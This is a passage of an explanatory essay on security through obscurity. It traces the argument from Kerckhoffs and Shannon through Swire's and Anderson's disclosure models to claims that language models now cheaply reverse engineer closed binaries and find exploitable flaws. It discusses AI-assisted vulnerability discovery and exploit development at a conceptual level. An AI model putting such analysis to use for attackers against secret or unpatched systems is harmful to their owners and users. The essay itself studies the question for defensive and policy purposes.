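# Security through obscurity and AI: does cheap analysis by language models expose secret software?

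## What it means to protect a system by keeping it secret

Security through obscurity means relying on attackers not knowing how a system works or where its flaws are. For example, a company might keep a product's code private, or an army might classify the design of a radio. Security specialists have distrusted the practice for more than a century, but it has survived, partly because skilled people need a long time to figure out how an unfamiliar system works. That may be changing, because language models (AI systems trained on text, including program code) have begun to do this work. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that a model from the AI company Anthropic did it even on software whose makers keep the code private.

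### A parcel locker and its software

Suppose a company makes a parcel locker, the Cubby, and sells it to apartment buildings. A resident types a code on the keypad, and a door opens. The company's programmers write the locker's instructions as source code, which is text that a trained person can read, with meaningful names and comments explaining why a line is there. Another program translates the source code into a binary, the machine code that the locker's processor runs. The translation removes most of the names and all of the comments. The software is closed-source because the company keeps the source code secret, but it can't do the same with the binary, since every locker it sells contains a copy.

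Somebody who buys a Cubby can copy the binary off the chip and reverse engineer it. Reverse engineering means working out how a product functions from the product itself. Tools turn the machine code into something that resembles source code, but a person still has to guess what each nameless piece is for. To make the guessing harder, a company can obfuscate its code, which means rewriting it so that it runs the same but is hard to understand.

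Now suppose the programmers assumed that nobody would type more than eight digits, so they left out the length check. A longer entry spills into a part of memory where it doesn't belong. A flaw like this, which lets someone make a system do what its owner forbids, is called a vulnerability. A tinkerer who types forty digits and sees the keypad freeze has a proof of concept, a demonstration that someone can trigger the flaw. To get at the parcels, the tinkerer needs an exploit, a working program or procedure that uses the vulnerability, in this case to open the door. Developing one can take a lot of work, and for many flaws nobody ever succeeds.

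Until the company learns of the flaw, it is a zero-day (the maker has had zero days to fix it). Once the company finds out, it releases a patch, a corrected version of the program that rejects long entries. But building managers put off updates. On every locker that still runs the old version, the flaw is now an N-day, a vulnerability that the maker has disclosed or patched but that remains on systems nobody has updated. The time between the release of a fix and its installation is the patch gap. This period is risky because anyone can compare the old binary with the new one and see what the company changed.

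### The rule against secret designs

The classic objection to obscurity predates computers. In 1883, when the French army was using code dictionaries that it had to keep out of enemy hands, the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published *La cryptographie militaire*. The second of his six requirements for a military cipher was that the system "must not require secrecy" (translated in Petitcolas 2023, *Kerckhoffs' Principle*), so that no harm would follow if the enemy obtained it. The modern statement of Kerckhoffs's principle is that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

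Kerckhoffs used "secret" to mean the tables, dictionaries and mechanical apparatus that make a cipher work, and he explicitly excluded the key. He argued that if many officers carry the secret object, the enemy may capture it in any engagement, so a cipher that depends on keeping it secret is suitable only for a few commanders-in-chief. He wanted the army to adopt a method that it could teach openly in its schools and that neighbouring countries could copy.

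Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory, made the same idea a working assumption. *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) assumes that "the enemy knows the system being used". Shannon granted that real codebreakers often don't know it, but he called the assumption "pessimistic and hence safe", and realistic in the long run, since a designer must expect the enemy to find out eventually. He also argued that uncertainty about the design is a weaker defence than it looks. If the enemy can't tell which of three familiar types of cipher produced a message, the choice of type is one more part of the key, with three possible values. A simple substitution cipher, which swaps each letter of the alphabet for another, already has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, and Shannon calculated that around 30 letters of intercepted English are enough to identify the right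 one. Tripling the number of possibilities would hardly slow the enemy down. This argument doesn't cover an entirely new design that the enemy has never imagined, but Shannon expected such secrets to come out eventually.

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder extended the rule from ciphers to computers. One of their eight design principles was open design: "The design should not be secret." Protection should depend instead on keys or passwords, which are easier to guard. Reviewers can then examine the mechanism without compromising it, and a sceptical customer can check it before relying on it. They added that it is "simply not realistic" to maintain secrecy for a system in wide distribution. The Cubby's makers are in this position, since they sell a copy of their secret with every locker. In a post to a network operators' mailing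 list, the computer scientist Steven Bellovin described the cautious version of this attitude, which is to assume when designing any new cipher device that serial number 1 goes to the Kremlin.

A secret key is acceptable where a secret design isn't because a key is easier to replace and its theft exposes less. Suppose the Cubby computes a daily courier code from its serial number and the date, using a formula that only the company knows. Anyone who works out the formula can open every Cubby ever sold until the company invents a new formula and installs it in every building. If the formula is public but each locker also holds its own long random number, the key, then a thief who steals one key can open only that locker, and only until someone changes the key. Petitcolas makes the general point that any secret is a potential source of breakage, so a designer should keep secrets few and easy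 to replace.

Keys have another advantage over secret designs, which the computer scientist Ed Felten raised in a comment under *Security Through Obscurity*, an essay from CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University. Unlike the odds that an adversary guesses a design, the odds that an adversary guesses a random key can be calculated, so a defender can decide whether the risk is tolerable.

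Changing keys also takes effort. Kerckhoffs thought it essential to be able to change them, but he also called this a deceptive advantage that an army would be wrong to count on through a long campaign. A company with lockers in four thousand lobbies has much the same problem when it needs to change their keys.

It is less clear how far Kerckhoffs's principle applies to modern software. Hoepman and Jacobs (2008), in *Increased security through open source*, point out that a system's design and its implementation hardly differed in Kerckhoffs's day. Today the difference is huge. The Cubby's makers could publish a full description of how their lockers check codes and still keep the source code private, and the source code is where the length check is missing. Kerckhoffs never had to consider whether his principle requires them to publish the source code too.

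### What secrecy still adds

Kerckhoffs objected to systems that *require* secrecy, but a system that doesn't require it can still have some. People tend to miss this distinction when they shorten the argument to "security through obscurity is bad" and conclude that hiding things is useless. In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) firmly favor openness but concede that the intuition behind obscurity is technically correct. If a system has the best available protections and its design is also kept secret, attackers may have a harder time because they first have to find out how it works. Hall, Mundahl and Park warn against making obscurity the main protection. Saltzer and Schroeder also offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, and accepted that "contracts, ignorance, or barbed wire fences" may supply part of the protection a system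 needs.

Gene Spafford, who wrote the CERIAS essay, makes the fullest case for obscurity as one layer of protection among several, although he had campaigned under the slogan "no security through obscurity" in talks and a textbook around 1990. He later thought that people had taken the slogan too far. He argued that hiding a design makes an attacker do more work, and that the extra probing may give the attacker away. He also maintained that most systems already rely on obscurity, and that it works in the sense that a flaw nobody has found yet isn't hurting anyone. But he called security that depends mainly on a secret brittle, because little or no protection is left once the secret is out. An attacker who discovers the secret quietly can also use it for a long time before the owner notices. Spafford therefore wanted enough layers of protection that a system can tolerate the discovery of a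 flaw until someone fixes it.

If secrecy adds a little and costs nothing, every owner should add it. The trouble is that it may cost something, because it also puts off the people who would have reported the flaw. Bellovin and Bush (2002), in *Security Through Obscurity Dangerous*, appeal to the history of cryptography, where open analysis has repeatedly exposed weaknesses that the authors of an algorithm had missed. (This only helps if people actually do the analysis, as Simson Garfinkel, Spafford's co-author on the textbook, remarked under the essay.)

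Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, turned the worry into a mathematical model. Its players are hackers, some good, who report the flaws they find, and some bad, who exploit or sell them. Each picks one system to examine, or none. Examining an open system is free and examining a closed one costs something. The first to find a flaw wins the system, and hacker *i*'s chance of being first is

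*w*(*sᵢ*) / [*w*(*s*₁) + … + *w*(*sₙ*)],

where *s* is a hacker's skill, *w* is a weight that rises with skill, and the sum runs over everyone who chose the same system. Good and bad hackers are equally skilled on average, but the bad ones tend to gain more from winning, because criminals and brokers pay better than bug reports do. The closed system therefore attracts mainly people who expect a large enough reward to cover the cost, and those are disproportionately bad. Park and Park prove that with enough hackers, in every equilibrium (a state where no player gains by switching), a bad hacker is likelier to be first into a closed system than into an open one.

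"Enough" hackers need not mean many. If on average five hackers choose a system, the chance that none does is below 0.7 percent, so a closed system is unlikely to be safe just because nobody tries to break into it. The assumption that examining an open system takes no effort is more delicate. The proof needs it to hold for at least some good hackers, and the result may not hold if the examination takes everyone a little effort. Park and Park also assume that outsiders can get into closed systems and that there are plenty of potential hackers. These assumptions fit commercial software reasonably well, but not a network that almost nobody can reach.

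### Access cost and analysis cost

Secrecy puts two separate obstacles in the way of studying a system. The access barrier is the difficulty of obtaining or reaching the system, and the analysis barrier is the difficulty of understanding it after that. For the Cubby, the access barrier is the price of a locker, and the analysis barrier is the weeks an engineer spends on the binary.

Once one attacker has analyzed a system, everybody can use the result. Kerckhoffs addressed a version of this problem in 1883. Some French authorities held that a cipher need only resist three or four hours of work, because orders in the field go out of date that quickly. Kerckhoffs replied that some messages matter for longer, and that an enemy who has broken one message can instantly read every later one in the same key. Similarly, what an engineer learns from a month of analyzing one Cubby applies to all of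 them.

The two costs give a rough ranking of systems, from least secret to most.

Anyone can easily obtain published code. Analysing it still takes effort, because a large program takes time to read and its flaws can be subtle, but the owner has given up secrecy as a defence and relies on the code being sound.

Anyone can buy code sold as a binary, and often download it for free. Secrecy therefore protects this code almost entirely through the difficulty of analyzing it. Of the four kinds of system, this one would lose the most protection if analysis became easy.

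Code that runs only on the owner's servers is harder for an attacker to obtain. Suppose the Cubby only forwards keystrokes, and a computer at the company's office decides whether to open the door. An attacker has no copy of that program and can only send it inputs and watch the outputs, which Hall and colleagues call black-box access. Attackers can learn a good deal this way, but every attempt passes through the owner's machines, where the owner can record, slow or block it. The protection is much weaker if someone steals the code, or if the server runs on published components that an attacker can study on their own computer.

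Outsiders can neither obtain nor reach some systems. An example is a military depot that uses lockers of its own design on a network with no outside connection. Almost all of the protection comes from the difficulty of getting access, and cheap analysis is of little use to an attacker who has nothing to analyse. If the depot bought ordinary Cubbies instead, an attacker could study one at leisure and would need access to the depot only for the attack itself.

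This is a ranking of secrecy, not security. Published code that many competent people have checked may well be harder to break than a sloppy program on an isolated network.

### Friction and hard barriers

Some defences add friction, which makes an attack tedious but doesn't stop a patient attacker, while others are hard barriers, which block the attack however hard the attacker tries.

Saltzer and Schroeder's four-letter password is a good example of friction. It has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities. Someone typing them at a terminal, at five seconds each, would need about 26 days without sleep to try them all, which is enough protection for many purposes. A computer that tries a million a second needs less than half a second. The same password now gives far less protection because each attempt takes the attacker so little time. The effort of analysing a binary is friction in the same sense,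 since the binary contains everything an engineer needs and the only obstacle is the labour of reading it.

The mechanism that keeps one program out of another's memory is an example of a hard barrier. In the scheme that Saltzer and Schroeder describe, special hardware stores the limits of the memory a program may use and checks every reference against them. An ordinary program cannot change those limits, so an attacker gains nothing by trying more addresses or by knowing the full design.

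Hard barriers do fail in practice, because people make mistakes building them. Saltzer and Schroeder observe that even when systematic attack is logically impossible, the attacker can still wait for the hardware to break down or search for an error in the implementation. They add that it is very difficult to estimate how long such a search will take. The search is a form of analysis, so easier analysis threatens hard barriers too, but only where their builders made mistakes.

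## The argument that AI removes this protection, and the models behind it

If the labour of reading a binary only slows attackers down, a machine that reads binaries cheaply should remove much of the protection. Several security writers drew this conclusion in 2026. Thomas and Erin Ptacek (2026), in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, wrote that "no defense looks flimsier now than closed source code". A reply on jericho.blog, *Vulnerability Research Isn't Cooked; It's Burned Beyond Recognition* (2026), accepts their forecast and objects only that it omits another big change. The newsletter Venture in Security (2026) announced the end of security by obscurity, and an opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine, *Open Source is the Tip of the Iceberg* (2026), advised companies to assume that obscurity gives them no protection. These writers rely mostly on experience and published demonstrations,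 and measure little themselves.

Put in order, their argument has five premises:

1. Secrecy protects a system mainly by making analysis slow and by requiring experts to do it.
2. Language models cut the cost of that analysis.
3. The saving reaches people who don't have a state's resources.
4. Secret systems contain more undiscovered flaws than published ones, and their owners fix them more slowly.
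5. Attackers can obtain the system, or at least reach it.

If all of this is true, secret systems lose more protection than other systems as AI improves. If analysis was never the main obstacle, or if models don't make it cheaper, very little changes. If analysis becomes cheaper only for governments, secret systems become more exposed to attackers who could often afford to break them anyway. An owner whose code has few flaws, or who fixes them quickly, can lose secrecy without much harm. Cheaper analysis doesn't help an attacker who has neither a copy of the system nor a connection to it.

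### Flaws that nobody could afford to look for

Most software flaws never cause harm. Venture in Security attributes this to attackers' limited time and attention, which forced them to choose between studying a few targets closely and trying crude methods on many. A flaw could survive for decades if it was too hard for the crude methods and the system containing it was too dull to attract close study.

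The Ptaceks call this a "scarcity of elite attention", and they illustrate it with fonts. The people who wrote the best exploits learned a great deal about how computers draw letters, because font code gave them a way into web browsers, which were valuable targets. Nobody put the same effort into routers or printers. A criminal who breaks into a hospital's network can demand a ransom, but a reliable way into a popular browser pays better, so the most talented people didn't target hospitals.

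Suppose (the figures are invented) that a flaw in the Cubby would let a thief take $3,000 worth of parcels before anyone noticed, but that finding it would take an engineer a month and cost $10,000. No sensible thief would pay for the search. If an AI agent (a language model that uses tools and works through many steps towards a goal) can find the flaw for $500, the search is worth paying for, even though the locker hasn't changed.

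This version of the argument applies to neglected software in general. An open-source printer program that nobody had read closely was safe for the same reason, and it too is exposed once close reading takes little effort. Secret systems lose the most protection only if the missing source code accounted for a large part of the attacker's work.

The Ptaceks give a reason to doubt that, describing reverse engineering as already "mostly a speed-bump even for entry-level teams". If they're right, closed code was a weak defence long before language models, and AI can't take much protection away from it. Researchers could test this directly by giving equally skilled people the same program, some with its source and some without, and comparing how long they take to find a flaw.

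### Why models might be good at this work

The Ptaceks estimate that vulnerability researchers spent a fifth of their time on computer science and the rest on "giant, time-consuming jigsaw puzzles". They think language models are unusually well suited to these puzzles because the models are trained on vast amounts of source code and all the documented types of flaw. Success is easy to check, since an exploit either works or doesn't, and an agent can keep searching all night. Models are also good at translation, and turning machine code back into source code is a kind of translation.

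Their main evidence is a conversation with Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, whose team had used the model Claude Opus 4.6 to find 500 validated high-severity vulnerabilities. When Carlini had the model check its own reports in a second pass, it confirmed almost all of them. However, the procedure he described starts from source code, so it shows that searching for vulnerabilities now takes little effort, but not how much the lack of source code still hinders an attacker.

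The Ptaceks also put their forecast to veteran researchers and reported the objections. One veteran agreed that agents would find zero-days in nearly everything, but regarded these as variations on well-documented flaws. Many techniques have never been written down, and it was unclear whether a model could rediscover them. The Ptaceks answer that the most damaging flaws tend to be boring. Another veteran expected layers of defence, such as sandboxes that isolate a program from the rest of the machine, to make exploits difficult even after flaws become easy to find. This objection is harder to dismiss, because a flaw that an attacker can't exploit does little damage. The Ptaceks predict that agents will get through these layers too, by treating each one as another instance of the same problem.

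A fair test would therefore run the same model on the same program with and without the source code, and count working exploits as well as flaws. Later laboratory tests come close to this design.

### Ability without skill

In 1998, seven members of the hacker group L0pht told a US Senate committee that they could take down the internet in half an hour. The security technologist Bruce Schneier remarks that there was some bravado in this, but breaking into computers did require skill at the time. In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, Schneier (2026) argues that the ability to do it no longer depends on having the skill. The first to attack without it were "script kiddies", who ran tools that other people had written and that they barely understood. As the tools spread, the number of possible attackers grew. AI widens the gap between skill and ability further, because a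 user can point a model at a system that no existing script was written to attack.

Schneier worries about who these new attackers will be. Any doctor could poison a patient, but few do, and Schneier credits their long training, which instils a moral code along with the knowledge. A reader of the blog suggested instead that people with bad intentions seldom have the patience for ten years of medical education. Both explanations raise the same worry about AI, because somebody who gets the ability from a model skips the training.

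An earlier essay, Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025), predicts that AI will turn "rare expertise into commodity capabilities" but that the most skilled people will keep an edge for now. Schneier also accepts that the tools work better in skilled hands. Experts may therefore gain more from AI than novices do, which would weaken the claim that the main change is in who can attack. The owner of a secret system would still have to worry about how capable novices become, even if experts remain more capable.

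AI companies can also refuse dangerous requests or keep their strongest models to themselves. Schneier doesn't expect such refusals to work in the long term, because anyone can download the parameters of open-weight models and run them without these restrictions. He calls these models just as good as the leading companies' own, whereas the Ptaceks expected Chinese open-weight models to catch up after about nine months. A lag of that length only delays the saving.

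Another of Schneier's readers objected that if a defence stops one unskilled person with a model, it stops all the others, so their number doesn't matter. This would be true if everyone launched the same attack on the same system. But a model's output varies from run to run, so repeated attempts can find different flaws, and ten thousand people will try more systems than one person. Some researchers have since given novices and experts the same tools and targets, which can show how much models help each group.

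### Flaws that "nobody but us" can use

Intelligence agencies have also relied on expertise being scarce. Foreign governments and the American government both run Windows. When the US National Security Agency (NSA) finds a flaw in it, the agency can report the flaw so that Microsoft can fix it for everyone, or keep quiet and spy through it, knowing that anyone else who finds it can do the same. *Nobody But Us* (Buchanan, 2017) describes how the NSA aimed to close the weaknesses that others could use and keep those so complex or inaccessible that only the United States could use them. The agency calls this NOBUS, short for "nobody but us".

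Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, argued that the agency had no legal or ethical duty to get an encryption weakness fixed if an attacker would need "four acres of Cray" supercomputers in the basement to use it. The example favours his argument because that many supercomputers would be hard to hide and even harder to put together at short notice. Buchanan cites an estimate that a machine costing several hundred million dollars could break the encryption that relies on one widely used prime number each year, and that breaking a single such prime would open two-thirds of the world's virtual private networks (the encrypted connections that companies use to reach their offices).

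Other American advantages came from geography and law. Many of the world's cables pass through the United States, and American courts can order American companies to hand over data. A model that reads code at low cost leaves these advantages in place, but it threatens the secrecy of software flaws that an agency keeps to itself because it thinks no rival is clever enough to find them.

That judgment was unreliable even before AI. Schneier on Security's *The NSA Is Hoarding Vulnerabilities* (2016) calls it prone to "both hubris and optimism". In August 2016 a group called the Shadow Brokers published 300 megabytes of NSA attack code, apparently stolen in 2013. By then other people had independently found many of the flaws the code used, so the NSA was not the only one able to find them.

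ETERNALBLUE was the most significant tool that the Shadow Brokers released. The NSA had reportedly used it against Windows for five years. Hackers got it from the leak and infected hundreds of thousands of computers that still lacked Microsoft's patch, forcing shutdowns across Britain's National Health Service. Because the hackers relied on a leak, the episode is not evidence that a rival could have found the flaw unaided.

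The rediscovery rate, the share of flaws that more than one party finds, is better evidence. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) put it at 12.7 percent overall, with 10.8 percent for the browser Chrome and 21.9 percent for the phone operating system Android over a shorter period. Earlier estimates ranged from 1 to 9 percent. Even at the higher rates, other parties will usually not find a flaw that an agency keeps secret.

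*Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (Ablon, Herr and colleagues, 2017) gives two possible reasons why searchers seldom find the same flaw: software may contain so many flaws that searchers find different ones, or flaws may be so hard to find that few people find any. If flaws are hard to find, cheap AI analysis lets many more people find the ones the agency keeps secret. If flaws are plentiful, a rival may find a different one in the same product, which would leave American computers exposed even though the agency's flaw stays secret. Searchers who use the same model may also tend to find the same flaws, which would raise the rediscovery rate. A rise in that rate since about 2025 would be strong evidence that people able to find flaws are no longer scarce.

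The agencies also no longer own the best tools. Uren (2026), in *America's Next Top (Cyber) Model*, argues that the NSA and the military's Cyber Command need access to every American AI company's models, since nobody can predict which will be best at finding flaws next. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier on Security, 2026) summarises an article that discusses AI-enabled flaw-finding in both the United States and China. An agency with early access to an unreleased model might still be the only one to know about some flaws until rivals get a model as good.

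### Unfound flaws and slow repairs

The claim that secret systems are in worse condition is based on the idea that code nobody looks at accumulates mistakes. *Open Source is the Tip of the Iceberg* gives hospital infusion pumps and MRI machines as examples. Their built-in software, or firmware, may not have changed since a regulator certified them a decade ago. Large companies run business applications with modules that nobody has substantially rewritten in 15 or 20 years. According to the article, more than 40 percent of the vulnerabilities that attackers exploited in 2025 involved products whose makers no longer issue patches.

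But these examples are old as well as secret, and their age may explain more than their secrecy does. Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, sort systems by how easily their owners can patch them and how easily anyone can verify a suspected flaw. Phones and browsers do well on both counts, although Apple keeps much of its phone software closed. Internet-connected fridges and industrial controllers do badly, and publishing their code wouldn't change that, because somebody would still have to install the update. The Ptaceks give the example of equipment in regional banks and hospital chains, where patching means driving to an inconvenient location and pressing a physical button.

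Owners can also use AI, and they have the source code. PentesterLab (2026), a site for security practitioners, objected to the general alarm roughly because people were watching attackers and ignoring what the same tools do for defenders. Venture in Security agrees that defenders have better information, since they know their own networks and can see activity outsiders can't, but doubts that they will use it quickly, because companies spend months deciding what an agent may touch while criminals just run one. Several large vendors have already scanned their private code with AI. The harder cases are the thousands of smaller manufacturers whose code no outsider has ever reviewed.

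To test the claim, researchers would have to search comparable open and closed programs with equal effort, then measure the time from the first report of each flaw to the installed patch. Counting published flaws would not be enough. A commenter at the Linux news site LWN, nim-nim (2026), argued in *Closed source also has similar problems* that announcing an exploit against free software carries much less legal risk than announcing one against a product "protected by expensive lawyers". If that opinion is right, the public record understates what people find in closed code.

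### Access, and Swire's model of disclosure

However cheap analysis becomes, attackers still have to get access to isolated networks and to programs that run on their owner's servers. Schneier and Raghavan recommend that owners who can't patch a system put it behind a restrictive, constantly updated firewall, so that attackers have trouble reaching any flaws it has.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's article, outsiders need less access than people think, because researchers found every major processor flaw of the past decade without the manufacturer's design files. They discovered Spectre and Meltdown, for example, by timing operations and reasoning from public manuals. This shows that a product's behaviour can reveal its secret design. But the researchers had the processors and could repeat an experiment as often as they liked, whereas the owner of a server can count an attacker's attempts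 and cut them off. Investigators could test how much this difference matters by recording, for each successful attack on secret software, whether the attacker had a copy beforehand.

The law professor Peter Swire built a general theory around repetition. *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) starts from two slogans that can't both be right everywhere. Computer security people say there is no security through obscurity, while soldiers in the Second World War learned that loose lips sink ships. In Swire's model, whether disclosure helps security depends on how much it helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Rating each as high or low gives four situations.

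| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: keep the secret | Information sharing: tell those who need to know |
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: secrecy gains almost nothing | Open source: publish |

Whether a disclosure helps attackers depends largely on what they could have learned without it. A hidden alarm in an apartment lobby may catch the first thief who trips it, before he can use what he learned. A tinkerer who freezes a Cubby's keypad at home can restart the locker and try something else. Swire calls a defence "unique" to the degree that each attack on it resembles a first attack. Secrecy works well for unique defences but badly for firewalls, mass-market software and encryption algorithms, because attackers can easily probe these as many times as they like.

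Disclosure helps defenders most when a product has many users whom the maker can't reach privately or order to install a fix. An army knows who its members are and can give them orders, so publication would add little.

Swire wrote long before language models, but they fit easily into his scheme. If anyone can learn a design from the binary with little effort, publishing the design gives attackers little they couldn't get anyway. Systems then move from the top row of the table to the bottom one. Some designs move from "military" to "public domain", where secrecy is merely pointless. Others move from "information sharing" to "open source", where secrecy does harm by keeping defenders ignorant. This happens only to systems that attackers can obtain or probe repeatedly, so a radio that never leaves a guarded base does not move.

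The model's weakness is that defenders have to estimate what attackers learn. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) called this harder than Swire allowed, and imagined the typical mistake: "Oh, no, that'll take them weeks to figure out." Such an estimate also goes out of date when analysis gets easier. The security researcher Dave Aitel objected more fundamentally to Swire's comparison of computers with physical defences. Aitel argued that you would notice today if someone stole your chair, but you may not notice that someone has hacked you. The Cubby's makers can't tell how many people have taken one apart, whereas a general who loses a position at least knows the enemy has been there.

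In *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* (2006), Swire also treats the effects of disclosure on security and competition as largely independent. A company may therefore have good competitive reasons to keep its code private long after secrecy has stopped protecting anyone from attack.

### Anderson's model of open and closed systems

The Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson had already proposed a formula for how much harder a closed system is to attack, which Swire's categories don't measure. In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), he argued that under ideal conditions open and closed systems are equally secure in the long run. He set out the assumptions more fully in a later chapter, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*.

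Anderson begins with an observation from safety engineering that engineers must test a large program for at least 100,000 hours to make it run that long between failures. In the first ten minutes, testers find a flaw that shows up about every ten minutes. After a million hours, they have found most flaws that show up more often than once in a million hours, but rarer ones remain.

To make this precise, suppose that a tester runs into flaw number *i* at an average rate of *rᵢ* per hour. The probability that the flaw is still there after *t* hours is exp(−*rᵢt*). The rate at which testers run into the remaining flaws, all taken together, is then

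*E* = *r*₁ exp(−*r*₁*t*) + *r*₂ exp(−*r*₂*t*) + … ≈ *K*/*t*,

where *K* is a constant that depends on the initial quality of the code. A lower *K* means better code. The average wait for the next flaw is *t*/*K* hours, so it grows in proportion to the testing already done. (The main text of both papers prints the sum without the leading *r*'s, which would count the surviving flaws instead of the rate of meeting them. Anderson's appendix includes them, and the result stands.)

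The rate falls only as 1/*t*, even though every term in the sum shrinks exponentially, because flaws differ enormously in rarity. In an appendix, Anderson derives a distribution in which the density of flaws with rate *r* is about *K*/*r*, so each tenfold range of rarity contains the same number of flaws, roughly 2.3*K*. After testers remove the flaws in one range, about as many remain in the next, rarer range. Multiplying the density by *r* cancels the *r*, and adding up exp(−*rt*) over all rates gives 1/*t*. Anderson proves only that *E* can't exceed a constant divided by *t*. The argument that *E* stays close to that limit is looser, and applies when the number of tests is far larger than the initial number of flaws and far smaller than the number of possible inputs.

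Now suppose that each flaw is λ times harder to find without the source code. If the owner's testers have the source and the attackers don't, attackers find flaws at the rate *K*/(λ*t*), so secrecy multiplies their work by λ. If the testers lack the source too, their *t* hours of testing are only as effective as *t*/λ hours with it, which leaves more of the easy flaws in place. The remaining flaws are then λ times easier to find, which cancels the attackers' λ-fold slowdown, and the rate is *K*/*t* again. The rate is also *K*/*t* in an open system, because everyone works faster but the remaining flaws are rarer. In this sense, opening a system helps both sides equally.

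Anderson thought the cancelling case was typical of commercial software. A few dozen insiders might test a product with the source for some months, and then tens of thousands of outside users would test it without. Even with λ at 100, the outsiders' testing would soon far outweigh the insiders'. The Cubby and infusion pumps are unlikely to attract that much outside testing. Insiders do most of the testing for products like these, so secrecy can multiply the attacker's work for years.

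### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Let *K* be 10 for the Cubby's software, and suppose the company's engineers have tested it for 100,000 hours, working with the source. The table gives the average effort an attacker needs to find one flaw, which is λ*t*/*K*.

| Situation | λ | Owner's testing (hours) | Attacker's effort per flaw (hours) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attacker has the source | 1 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
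| No source, before AI | 50 | 100,000 | 500,000 |
| No source, with AI | 2 | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| The same, after the owner tests ten times as long | 2 | 1,000,000 | 200,000 |

When AI reduces λ from 50 to 2, the attacker's work falls by 96 percent. An identical program with published code loses no protection from this change, because its attackers never had to do the extra work. The secret program therefore loses more protection, but attacking it still takes 20,000 hours, twice as long as attacking the published one.

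The owner can recover some of this protection by testing more. In the model, raising the testing total from 100,000 to a million hours uncovers about 23 more flaws, and once the company has fixed them the attacker needs 200,000 hours. To get back to 500,000, the company would need 2.5 million hours of testing in all. A locker company could not do that with human engineers, but perhaps could with AI agents. AI may also make each hour of searching cheaper, with or without the source code. The example leaves this out because both the attackers and the owner could then afford more hours.

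The starting value of λ matters more than anything else in the table. Anderson cites an estimate of 3 to 5 for mature systems. With λ at 4, the attacker would have needed 40,000 hours before AI and 20,000 after, so AI would only halve the work. This is a numerical example of the Ptaceks' speed bump. The argument that AI has removed a great deal of secret software's protection therefore requires λ to have been large.

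### What breaks the symmetry

The equal treatment of attackers and defenders depends on four assumptions: there are enough flaws for statistics to work, the flaws are independent of one another, people find them at random, and the owner fixes each one as soon as somebody finds it. Anderson compares the result to a theorem in economics that every well-behaved type of auction raises the same revenue under ideal conditions. Real auctions raise different amounts, and the theorem is useful because it helps economists see where to look for the reasons.

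Flaws may not be discovered independently, and this can help either attackers or owners. Programmers tend to repeat similar mistakes, so one discovery can lead attackers to many others. The chips that banks used to protect cash machine PINs had attracted little outside attention for about 20 years. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others quickly found many more. But if attackers and owners use the same model, an owner who runs it before release should remove many of the flaws that attackers would have found with it.

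Attackers also have the advantage of needing only one flaw. Anderson imagines a system with a million flaws, each of which would take a billion hours to find. An attacker will find one in about a thousand hours. A defender who searches for a million hours will find about a thousand, and has a 99.9 percent chance of missing the one the attacker found. Cheap analysis doesn't remove this imbalance unless the defender can afford to search nearly everything.

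Code quality and the motivation of testers may also differ between open and closed software. When Anderson wrote the later chapter, Windows and Linux each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year, although Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users to find them. On a simple reading of the formula, Windows should have been 10 to 20 times more reliable. Anderson inferred that Linux made up the difference with better initial code or more effective testing. If closed software generally has worse initial code or less effective testing, its owners have more repairs to make than in the worked example.

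The weakest assumption is that owners fix flaws immediately. Anderson already had examples of delay. IBM used to fix a mainframe flaw the eighth time customers reported it, and one vendor, given nine months' notice before Anderson's team published an attack, spent the whole period arguing about which department was to blame. With AI, the backlog of unfixed flaws can grow much faster. The policy group Aspen Digital concluded in 2026 that the constraints were now checking reports, maintainers' time and the speed at which users can absorb patches, rather than finding flaws.

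A fix can endanger systems that are slow to install it. Anderson cites an argument by the computer scientist Eric Rescorla that, if flaws are independent, fixing one barely hardens the patched systems but makes the unpatched ones trivial to attack. In the worked example, the 200,000 hours apply only to lockers that have received the fixes. On a Cubby that nobody updates, an attacker still needs 20,000 hours to find a flaw from scratch, but far fewer to find one by comparing the patched binary with the old one.

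## Secret designs that people broke before language models

Anderson's model depends heavily on how much extra work a secret design causes an attacker, but the model can't provide that number. Past breaks give a rough idea of it, because we can compare how long a secret lasted with how long someone needed to work it out.

### The locks of 1851

A padlock hung in the window of Joseph Bramah's London shop for 61 years, with an offer of two hundred guineas to anyone who could open it without the key. The American locksmith Alfred Charles Hobbs began work on it in July 1851 and opened it after 51 hours spread over 16 days. Two days before he started, he had picked a Chubb Detector lock, the benchmark of British lock-making, on a vault door in 25 minutes. Alexander Gostev of the security company Kaspersky retells the story in a column about AI.

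The lock may have gone 61 years without a winner mainly because hardly anyone who could open it had spent two weeks trying. Opening it took only 51 hours, so the long record was weaker evidence of a good lock than it seemed.

Both makers had patented their designs, so the mechanisms weren't secret. Critics instead questioned whether it was responsible to publish the locks' weaknesses in such detail. Hobbs replied in 1853 that rogues "know already much more than we can teach them". His claim was hard to check because burglars kept their methods to themselves, but the makers did improve their locks.

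### A cipher in a billion cards

The MIFARE Classic is a chip used in contactless cards. London's Oyster card and the Dutch OV-chipkaart used it for fares, and many offices used it for their doors. Its maker, NXP, a spin-off from Philips, kept the chip's cipher as a trade secret. The cipher existed only as circuitry, so an attacker had no binary to read. It stayed undisclosed for 14 years, while NXP shipped more than a billion units.

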